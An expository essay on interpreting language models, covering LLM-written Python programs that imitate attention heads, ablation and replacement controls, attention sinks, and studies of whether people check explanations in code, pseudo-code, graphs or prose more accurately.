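Hayes and colleagues run programs inside a language model, each replacing a calculation that the network normally does with its weights. These programs are surrogates, like those fitted to whole classifiers, but each imitates a single attention head.

A language model keeps a hidden state for each token of a text. An attention head moves information between these hidden states. For each token, it gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It then adds the following to the hidden state of token $i$:

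$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W x_j.$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives it, and $W$ is a learned matrix that determines what information the head takes and the form in which the head passes it on. The weights $A$ form the head's attention pattern. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the choice of which tokens to draw on is completely separable from what the head takes from them. Hayes and colleagues' programs produce $A$ but not $W$, so even a perfect program describes only part of what a head does.

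### From recorded patterns to programs

The study covers every head in four models: BERT-base and GPT-2 (144 each), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3B (672). For each head, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record the head's attention patterns.
2. Show Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the largest 2.5% of the weights and the tokens they connect. Ask it for a Python function that takes only the text and returns a complete pattern.
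3. Run the function and score its pattern against the real one. A malformed function scores zero.
4. Show Claude the examples on which the function did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
5. Keep whichever version scores higher on stories that Claude hasn't seen.

The functions can use language-processing libraries, so they can refer to parts of speech as well as particular words and positions. Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidates for all four models, which cost about $150.

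Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the high-scoring programs aren't particularly complex. The simplest version of a common type would be:

```python
import numpy as np

def first_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    attention = np.zeros((n, n))
    attention[:, 0] = 1.0
    return attention
```

This program makes every token put all its weight on the first token, whatever the text says.

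### Measuring overlap

The score is the overlap between the real pattern $A$ and the program's pattern $\hat A$, called intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

Suppose a text has two tokens and the head's rows of weights are (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.3). The first-token program returns (1, 0) for both rows, so its score is

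$$\frac{1+0+0.7+0}{1+0+1+0.3}=\frac{1.7}{2.3}\approx0.74.$$

The program puts 1.7 of the 2 units of weight, or 85%, in the right place, but its score is lower than that share. When every row adds up to 1 and a share $s$ of the weight is in the right place, the score is $s/(2-s)$, so a score of 0.70 means that 82% of the weight is in the right place, and 0.40 means 57%.

A score also needs a baseline for comparison, because in GPT-2 and the two Llama models the first token can attend only to itself, so any sensible program gets the first row right. On this two-token text, a program that divides each token's weight equally among the available tokens would score 0.82, better than the first-token program. On the actual stories, the best program for each head did significantly better than equal weights or random choices in every model.

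A program can score very high and still make an important mistake. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the first token by default and becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Suppose the head becomes active once in a text of 100 tokens. A program that always puts the weight on the first token gets 99 rows right and one completely wrong, for a score of 99/101, or 0.98, but the wrong row is the only one in which the head was active.

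In the main text, Hayes and colleagues give average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, and suggest that heads in larger models have narrower roles that are easier to describe. That claim is shaky because their appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%, and describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's, although the main text ranks Llama-3B highest. In both sets of figures, the programs put most of the attention weight on the right tokens on average, but a substantial fraction of heads score below 40%. BERT's heads are the hardest to imitate, and they can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

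### Replacing heads with programs

A program that closely matches recorded attention patterns could still omit small weights that the model's predictions depend on. Hayes and colleagues therefore put the programs into the network. As the model processes a text, the program computes a pattern from the words, and the head uses that pattern instead of its own. Everything else, including $W$, stays the same. If the program has missed something important, the model's predictions get worse.

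Their main measure of this damage is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. If it gives $N$ tokens the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\right).$$

Replacing 25% of the attention heads with programs raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16% on average. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and a 16% increase would raise its perplexity to 11.6.

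Since Claude had written the programs from attention patterns on the same kind of story, Hayes and colleagues also tested the programs on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. Accuracy didn't fall significantly until programs had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads.

To interpret these results, they made two other changes to the same heads in the same order. One set each head's contribution to zero, and the other gave each head a program from the wrong category. Claude had sorted the programs into six categories, such as first-token programs and programs based on syntax.

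| Change to the heads | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|
| Best-matching program | Rises slowly |
| Program from the wrong category | Rises by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads |
| Contribution set to zero | Rises faster than with programs in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level tested; in TinyLlama, no different from programs below about a quarter of heads |

The wrong-category result shows that the test can detect a bad program. But a wrong program is easy to outperform, because it can do more harm than no program. If a head normally adds almost nothing to the hidden states, a program that attends to the previous word makes it add unwanted information at every token. Setting the head to zero only removes its contribution, so it is a harder control to beat.

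### Heads that the model can do without

In TinyLlama, deleting the heads that programs matched best did no more damage than replacing them with those programs, up to about 176 of the model's 704 heads. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to the heads being largely attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first token and contribute little.

Attention sinks arise because a head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to put its weight somewhere. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that attending to the first token leaves the hidden states almost unchanged. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a simplified, one-layer network must form a sink to act only when a particular trigger appears. The 2026 paper also describes a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to the first token on Wikipedia text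 but has varied patterns on computer code. A program fitted to that head on children's stories would probably attend to the first token and so mispredict the head's behaviour on code.

On question answering, replacing heads with programs and deleting them give nearly the same scores until about half the heads are replaced or deleted in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. GPT-2 can still answer these questions with 40% of its heads replaced, but this doesn't support the programs, because it does about as well with those heads deleted. Hayes and colleagues suggest that some small improvements in accuracy at low levels of replacement may come from an effect like pruning.

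The order of replacement makes the problem worse. Hayes and colleagues first replace the heads with the highest overlap scores, and a sink has a high score because its pattern is easy to write in code. They report that the higher a head's score, the less damage it does to replace the head with a program. This could be because accurate programs preserve what heads do or because the heads that are easiest to imitate matter least, and both are probably true to some extent.

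One way to separate them would be to calculate how much of the damage from deleting a head its program prevents:

$$\frac{P_{\text{deleted}}-P_{\text{program}}}{P_{\text{deleted}}-P_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $P$ is a perplexity. If deleting a head raises perplexity from 10 to 15 and a program keeps it at 11, the program prevents 80% of the damage. If deletion raises it only to 10.01, there is almost nothing to prevent, and the head can't provide a useful test of its program. By this standard, the evidence from GPT-2 and Llama-3B on TinyStories is much better than the evidence from TinyLlama's first quarter.

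Trained models can do without many of their attention heads. Michel (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed a large percentage of heads without significantly affecting performance. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 heads in the part of an English–Russian translation model that processes the source sentence. The model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell by only 0.15 points. Heads with specialised roles were the last to be removed.

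#### A control that ignores the text

A program may work better than deleting a head without capturing how the head responds to words. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention patterns with their average over many texts, so the weights no longer depended on the input. In BERT-type models, replacing half the heads caused little or no loss in performance, and replacing all of them reduced performance by 8% on average.

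In their results for one of these models, RoBERTa, replacing the attention patterns with fixed averages that ignore the words lowered the score much less than setting the patterns to zero. On a task that involves finding names in text, the model scored 0.92 with its own patterns, 0.89 with the averages and 0.57 with all the patterns set to zero.

Hayes and colleagues didn't compare their programs with a fixed, average attention pattern. If an average pattern did as well as a program that looks for verbs or names, the program's conditions about words would add nothing to the result. Programs might beat this control more easily in newer models, since Hassid and colleagues found that better-performing models lost more performance when their attention patterns were fixed. However, Hassid and colleagues trained a classifier on top of each altered model, and the classifier could partly adapt to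 the change, whereas Hayes and colleagues measured the language model's own predictions.

#### Later heads can compensate

A small rise in perplexity might also mean that the rest of the network has compensated for a program's mistakes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many individual heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, though the repair was imperfect. Compensation can also occur when a head is set to zero, so it doesn't easily explain why programs did better than deletion in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. But it makes the 16% figure by itself a poor guide to the programs' accuracy.

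Hayes and colleagues want to explain every head, because understanding even those that a prediction doesn't need may help researchers anticipate how a model will behave on new kinds of input. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that some sink heads may be expendable, even though removing the first token can badly damage a model. A first-token program that accurately identifies a head as inactive on stories is useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for a description of what the head does when active.

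### Programs written for other heads

The program that best matched a head was usually one that Claude had written for a different head. Only 6 of GPT-2's 144 heads and 1 of TinyLlama's 704 were best matched by the program written for them. Choosing from the whole library raised the average overlap by 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.39 in TinyLlama. Subtracting these gains from the averages in the appendix would give the heads' own programs an average overlap of only about 0.46 in GPT-2 and 0.28 in TinyLlama.

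Hayes and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. If 50 heads attend to the previous word, one accurate program should fit them all. But it also means that the best explanation of a head usually came from trying the whole library and keeping the closest match, and rarely from Claude's reading of that head's pattern.

Matching programs to heads affects how much a reader can trust the English in the code. Each program has a docstring, a note at the top that describes what the function does but has no effect on the attention pattern. After the matching, a head's docstring usually comes from a program meant for another head. Hayes and colleagues also formed their six categories from these docstrings, and they warn that programs within a category can behave quite differently. The first-token category, for instance, includes programs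 that sometimes do something other than attend to the first token.

Choosing the best of many programs can also favour one that fits the sampled stories by luck. Testing it on new stories would show how much of the overlap remains, but might not settle which program is right. For example, a first-token program and one that adds a rule about apostrophes could score almost the same on text with few apostrophes.

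### Why prose can't take the head's place

Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of language models' internals, describes one attention pattern on its *oai_attention-head* page as "attends to the token 'iPhone' from the token 'Android'". The example sentence, about loving an iPhone more than an Android, has nine tokens including the start marker, so a head in a model that reads from left to right needs 45 weights. The description identifies one connection without its weight and gives no information about the other 44. A program has to return all 45 weights, even if many of them are wrong.

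A network can't use a free-text description until it is turned into numbers, and researchers have used language models to do this. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes OpenAI's 2023 study of neurons, in which GPT-4 read a description of a neuron and predicted how active it would be on new text. The experimenters then replaced the neuron's real activity with the predictions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this on a larger scale in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They first replaced one part of a small model, Pythia 160M, with a network of 32,768 simpler units, of which only 32 are active at each token. One language model wrote a one-sentence description of each unit, and another, Llama 3 8B, predicted the units' activity from the descriptions. When they replaced all the units' activity with these predictions, Pythia performed about as badly as when they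 set that part's output to zero.

Paulo and Belrose blame descriptions that aren't specific enough. Even if Llama correctly recognised an inactive unit 99% of the time, it would wrongly activate more than 300 units at each token, about ten times the number that should be active. The actual rate was around 80%, which would mean more than 6,000 false activations per token. They adjusted the predictions so that each unit was active about as often as it should be, but this also turned off units that Llama had correctly predicted to be active.

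This doesn't show that code would have done better, because Hayes and colleagues replaced a different kind of component in different models. The tests also measure different things. When a language model interprets the description, a failure could come from the description or the model. Python runs a program the same way every time, so if the replacement goes badly, the program's pattern is at fault.

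Prose can describe what happens inside a network to some extent if a stronger interpreter reads it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a hidden state in prose and a second to rebuild the state from the description. The rebuilt states accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

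In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A description of its hidden state suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and pushed Claude's actual state in the direction of the difference between the two. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

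Prose can therefore be substituted into a model's computations if a second network translates it, contrary to Hayes and colleagues' view. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the two networks don't have to use words with their ordinary meanings. The descriptions also sometimes include false statements about the text. A reader can't be sure that the second network interprets a description the same way they do.

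### From a head's pattern to a prediction

Even an accurate program for a head leaves most of a prediction unexplained. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued it with "Sally". An earlier analysis had shown that the model drew on the first "Sally". Kamath and colleagues say that this finding isn't a useful explanation because it doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another.

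A program could reproduce this connection by looking for an earlier copy of the current token and attending to whatever followed it:

```python
for i in range(len(tokens)):
    for j in range(1, i):
        if tokens[j - 1] == tokens[i]:
            attention[i, j] = 1.0
```

At the second "Aunt", this code finds the first "Aunt" and attends to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues examined the heads and found that they combined two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the signal for an aunt's or uncle's name, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The code matches the attention pattern on this sentence but has no step for that signal. If the text had ended with "Uncle" instead, the heads might still have attended to "Sally", but the code would have found no match.

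Replacing the heads with this program might not reveal the difference, because the network receives only the pattern, not the reason for it. The hidden states at the word "Sally" would still contain the signal, and $W$ would still pass on the same information. Substitution tests whether the pattern is good enough for the model to use on the texts the experimenters try.

The prediction also depends on how the model uses the information after a head has moved it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* points out that a neuron active at full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Knowing when the neuron is active doesn't settle which, and the same is true of a head that attends to full stops.

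Kamath and colleagues had to trace which heads carried information between particular tokens and then intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to test their account of "Sally". Even a complete set of programs for attention patterns would leave out the matrices that determine what information each head moves and the layers between the heads that transform it. If a bank's language model refused an applicant a loan, a program might accurately show that one head attends to the word "missed" in her file. She still wouldn't know whether the missed payment counted against her, or whether the model would have refused her without it.

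## Whether people check code more accurately than prose

Even an accurate program explains little to someone who can't follow it or notice its mistakes. Lyu and colleagues' crowd-workers rated only the plausibility of reasoning chains. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether people can find errors. In the study, 125 undergraduates each checked ten solutions to school math problems from GSM8K. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistaken unit conversion. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

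### One solution in four formats

One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. In plain text, a solution might read:

> The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, which is 60 / 12 = 5 feet. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, which is 120 / 12 = 10 feet. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

The same steps in pseudo-code, which looks like a program but is meant for people to read, might be:

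```python
width_in = 10 * 6             # 60
width_ft = width_in / 12      # 5
length_in = 20 * 6            # 120
length_ft = length_in / 12    # 10
area = width_ft * length_ft   # 50
```

A planted unit error might divide by 10 instead of 12. To keep the content the same in every format, Zhou and colleagues first had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label the facts, steps and calculations in each solution. A language model then put the labelled material into one of four fixed templates, and each student saw only one of them:

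- Plain text presented the solution as ordinary paragraphs.
- Interactive text broke it into highlighted blocks, which the student went through one at a time.
- Interactive pseudo-code gave each step its own line, next to a panel with the current value of each variable.
- The interactive graph drew quantities as boxes and joined them with lines for the operations, with some text underneath.

Unlike the plain text, the three interactive formats also kept the problem and a summary of its quantities on the left of the screen, gave each variable its own colour, and had buttons for moving back and forth through the solution.

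### What the students caught

| Format | Correct verdicts | Found the wrong step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students with pseudo-code scored 9 points higher on verdict accuracy than students with plain text, and 14 points higher on finding the wrong step. But these two formats differ in much more than notation. Pseudo-code and interactive text share the summary, the colours and the buttons, so they give the fairest comparison of code with prose. Pseudo-code beats interactive text by only 1.9 points on verdict accuracy and 0.8 points on finding the wrong step.

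No difference in verdicts between the interactive formats was statistically significant, so the gain over plain text may come from the interactive features rather than from code. With about 31 students per format, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either notation.

The statistics also contain at least one mistake. Zhou and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups differ, on verdicts, on finding the wrong step and on time. They report the same result for all three, $H(3)=13.12$ with $p=0.004$. Different measurements are very unlikely to give identical results, so at least two of these were probably copied by accident. The result for time is the least believable, because the averages differ by less than 7 seconds while individual times have a standard deviation of around 40 seconds.

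Separate tests of each interactive format against plain text are better evidence. People gave significantly more correct verdicts with each of the three formats than with plain text, though the result for interactive text was only narrowly significant ($p=0.047$). Even these tests include an impossible statistic for finding the wrong step, a Mann–Whitney $U$ of 300.8, since $U$ can only be a whole number or end in .5.

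The experiment also left out the main advantage of a real program, which is that a computer can run it. The students could only play, pause and step through a prepared pseudo-code solution. If Python had run the five lines above, it would have calculated the area, so nobody would have needed to check the multiplication. But a division by 10 would still have run without an error, and a person would have had to notice that it should be 12, the number of inches in a foot.

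### Better checking or more suspicion

Because nine of every ten solutions were wrong, a student who rejected everything without reading would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. A format could therefore raise the number of correct verdicts just by making students more suspicious. Each student saw only one correct solution, which is too few to show whether students became more suspicious. Finding the wrong step is a better measure, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a random guess would usually miss. Zhou and colleagues included a wrong solution for each of the nine types of error, but didn't add nine correct ones because they wanted to avoid tiring the students with 18 solutions.

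A balanced test suggests that the concern is justified. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a language model highlights the facts it uses. This method inspired the colours in Zhou and colleagues' interfaces. In the paper's user study, 63 students checked answers with or without highlights, and half of the answers were correct. With highlights, they recognised 84.5% of correct answers, compared with 78.8% without, but caught only 54.8% of wrong answers, compared with 72.2% without. They also decided about a quarter faster with highlights. The highlights seem to have made people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right.

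Whether such highlights help overall depends on how often the model is right. If a share $q$ of its answers is correct, highlights raise the total number of correct judgments only when

$$5.7\,q>17.4\,(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 75%. Even then, people would miss more of the wrong answers, and those are the main reason to check. If colour has the same effect in Zhou and colleagues' interfaces, it can't explain why students there caught more errors, so the summary or the step-by-step layout is a likelier cause.

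### When a graph helps

The graph had the best scores in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but a larger experiment suggests that the best format depends on the task. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 204 people a language model's reasons either as an interactive graph or as text with headings and bullet points. Both contained the same statements, and the text was better organised than Zhou and colleagues' plain paragraphs. Participants answered 15 questions, read the reasons for the model's answer to each, and could then change their own answers. The model's answer was wrong for five of the questions.

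On word problems about order and timing, people with the graph followed the wrong reasoning 14.4 percentage points less often. The benefit came from the hard questions, where the difference was 19.9 points. But on puzzles about visual patterns, people with the graph rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one 23.3 points less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that a graph of statements suits a chain of logic, but that in a visual puzzle people have to keep looking back and forth between the graph and the pictures.

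People's preferences didn't reliably match the format that helped them. They found the graph less satisfying than text on the word problems, even though it helped them there, and more satisfying on the visual puzzles, where it didn't help. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study were most satisfied with the graph and found pseudo-code the most engaging, but these ratings are weak evidence of which format would help them catch errors.

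### A notation between code and prose

Prose and Python aren't the only choices. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a small language for describing features, which are patterns in a language model's hidden states that become active on certain kinds of text. Its name comes from regular expressions, or regexes, which programmers use to search for patterns of characters. These are its main parts:

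| Notation | Matches |
|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | the exact text "color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| `[:field color:]` | members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |

One feature in GPT-2 is active on times followed by "p.m." A prose description of it was "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". The semantic regex was:

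```text
[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]
```

A semantic regex is stricter than prose, but an interpreter can't run it by itself. Ordinary software can search for the exact characters "p.m.", but a person or a language model has to decide what counts as a time or a political context.

#### Accuracy and consistency

Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used GPT-4o mini again to test the descriptions. In the detection test, it used the description to pick out texts that activate the feature from a set that also included random texts. In the clarity test, it wrote new texts to fit the description, and the researchers measured how strongly those texts activated the feature. In the faithfulness test, the researchers strengthened or removed the feature while the model being studied was writing, and tested whether the description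 matched the resulting text.

The table compares semantic regexes with two ways of writing prose descriptions, one from the feature's 5 strongest examples and one from its 20 strongest. The scores are averages for GPT-2, and higher is better:

| Test | Prose, 5 examples | Prose, 20 examples | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

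Boggust and colleagues' results suggest that semantic regexes are somewhat less accurate than the best prose but much shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the better prose method. Their conclusion that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language is too generous. Over six tests on each of three sets of features, semantic regexes had a lower average score than the better prose method in 17 of 18 comparisons. Some of the gaps are small, and part of the difference may be due to the evaluator, which was trained on a large amount of English but had to learn the notation from a short description in the prompt.

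Semantic regexes were also more consistent than prose descriptions. When GPT-4o mini described the same feature several times from different examples, it wrote an identical semantic regex 33.6% of the time. It wrote identical prose 12.2% of the time with 5 examples and 0% with 20. This test favours a short, restricted notation, because two prose descriptions can mean the same thing in different words. But exact repetition is useful to a researcher who wants software to find duplicate features. For example, two features that respond to the word "Advertisement" had identical semantic regexes, but their prose descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers".

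#### What readers did with it

In a user study, 24 AI experts from the researchers' own organisation read descriptions of features. For each one, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. If the phrases activated it by $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and the near miss by $b$, the score was

$$\max(a_1,a_2,a_3)-b.$$

A high score means the reader understood where the feature's boundary lies. On 9 of the 12 features, readers of the semantic regex scored at least as high as readers of the prose. Everyone who saw the semantic regex for the "p.m." feature included "p.m." in their phrases, but one person who read the prose thought the feature covered any time in the evening and left "p.m." out.

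Prose did much better than semantic regexes on two features. One was active on days of the week within full sentences. Its semantic regex, `[:field days of the week:]`, led many people to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The prose described days "indicating specific events", and those extra words prompted longer phrases that activated it more strongly, although extra words confused readers in other cases.

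The evidence is thin, with an average of only six people per description of each feature, and Boggust and colleagues intended the study mainly to give qualitative insight. They also chose features for which both descriptions were accurate, so the study doesn't show how well readers cope with an inaccurate one. Participants needed only brief instructions, but they worked with language models and were probably used to formal notation, so a loan applicant might find the brackets and colons much harder.

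### Readers who don't program

Zhou and colleagues suggest that pseudo-code's syntax may have taken extra effort for students who weren't used to reading code. Of the students who used pseudo-code, only 57% were neutral or positive about the step-by-step display, compared with 97% for the graph. But the pseudo-code interface was the only interactive one that didn't reveal the solution one step at a time, so the low rating may be due more to the display than to the code.

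*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that beginners predicted a function's output less accurately from code than from prose. The 32 students, who had taken a single programming course, first read a prose description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read code that a language model had written for the same problem and predicted what the code would return. They got all three outputs right in 59.3% of tasks with the description but only 32.5% with the code.

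Half of the code samples had bugs, and students did significantly worse on those. One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. The central lines of a faulty version were:

```python
words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
words.sort()
words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
```

The function should return "god", "tac" for the list "dog", "cat". This version reverses the words a second time and returns "dog", "cat". A reader has to know that `[::-1]` reverses a word to see this, and one student wrote that they had never seen two colons used that way. More than half of the students came across Python features they didn't know.

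Even students who understood the problem often misread the code. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same output for the code as for the description at least once when the code returned something else. Zi and colleagues think the students assumed the code was correct and worked out what it was meant to do rather than what it did. People could misread a program explanation in the same way. A loan officer who expects the bank's model to refuse people with heavy debts may see that rule in a program that contains a slightly different one.

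These results don't mean that prose is a better explanation. The description specified only what the function should do, so a person who predicted from it alone would have been wrong about every bug that affected the output. The code was also compact in a way that suits experienced programmers. A beginner would probably find the four-line lending program easier, because it uses only comparisons, a division and a few `if` statements.

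### Translating the rules into English

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether translating formal rules into ordinary language helps people check them. Most of the 62 participants had little or no experience of formal logic. They saw a position in a game of capture the flag and a rule for one team's movements, written as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win.

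Participants were right only 45% of the time, with three answers to choose from. They preferred English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This may be because the hard part is thinking of a plan that obeys the rule and still loses, whatever format the rule is in. For example, a rule in plain English might require a robot to reach the flag and return home within 20 moves. The sentence is easy to understand, but it doesn't forbid the robot from running into an opponent on the way. When a rule allowed a losing plan, participants were more often wrong than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people found one winning plan and stopped looking.

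In a study by Siu and colleagues, people with experience of formal logic scored somewhat higher than others, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret rules written in this kind of logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well people understand logical conditions on a Python function's output and reached the conclusion in its title.

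#### What a prose gloss adds or hides

An English explanation of a program can leave out an important detail. The second rule in the lending program is `if missed > 0 and debt / income > 0.30: return "refuse"`. A language model might summarise it as "applicants who have missed a payment face a stricter debt limit". This summary is true and easy to read, but it would be equally true if the limit were 20% or 35%. Nothing ensures that the summary matches the code, which is also the case for the comments in Lyu and colleagues' programs.

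Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* by using mostly fixed rules to translate code into English. In that style, the line would become something like "if missed is greater than 0 and debt divided by income is greater than 0.30, the output is 'refuse'". The sentence is clumsy, but it keeps the number and changes when the code changes.

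To find out how many mistakes such a translation would reveal, Yuan and colleagues collected bugs in programs written by two language models. Two experienced programmers judged that 156 of 191 bugs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of 203 by Claude Opus 4.7 were visible in the English version. The largest group came from requests that left something unspecified. For example, a program might silently return a default value when the user would have wanted an error message. Someone who can't program could object to that if the English version mentioned it.

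These figures, 82% and 83%, are closer to an upper limit than to what ordinary readers would achieve. The programmers had the code, the failed tests and the error messages in front of them, so they already knew that something was wrong. Yuan and colleagues use a language model to compare the translation with the original request and highlight suspicious lines, so that users don't have to read all of it. As a result, a user may never look at a mistake the model misses.

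Most of the remaining bugs depended on how Python or one of its libraries works. An English version can name the library function that a program calls, but a reader who doesn't know the function can't judge whether it is the right one. Yuan and colleagues leave these cases to automatic checks. The lending program has a small problem of this kind, because it will crash for an applicant with no income. "Debt divided by income" is clear English, but a reader who has never programmed may not realise that it can cause a crash.
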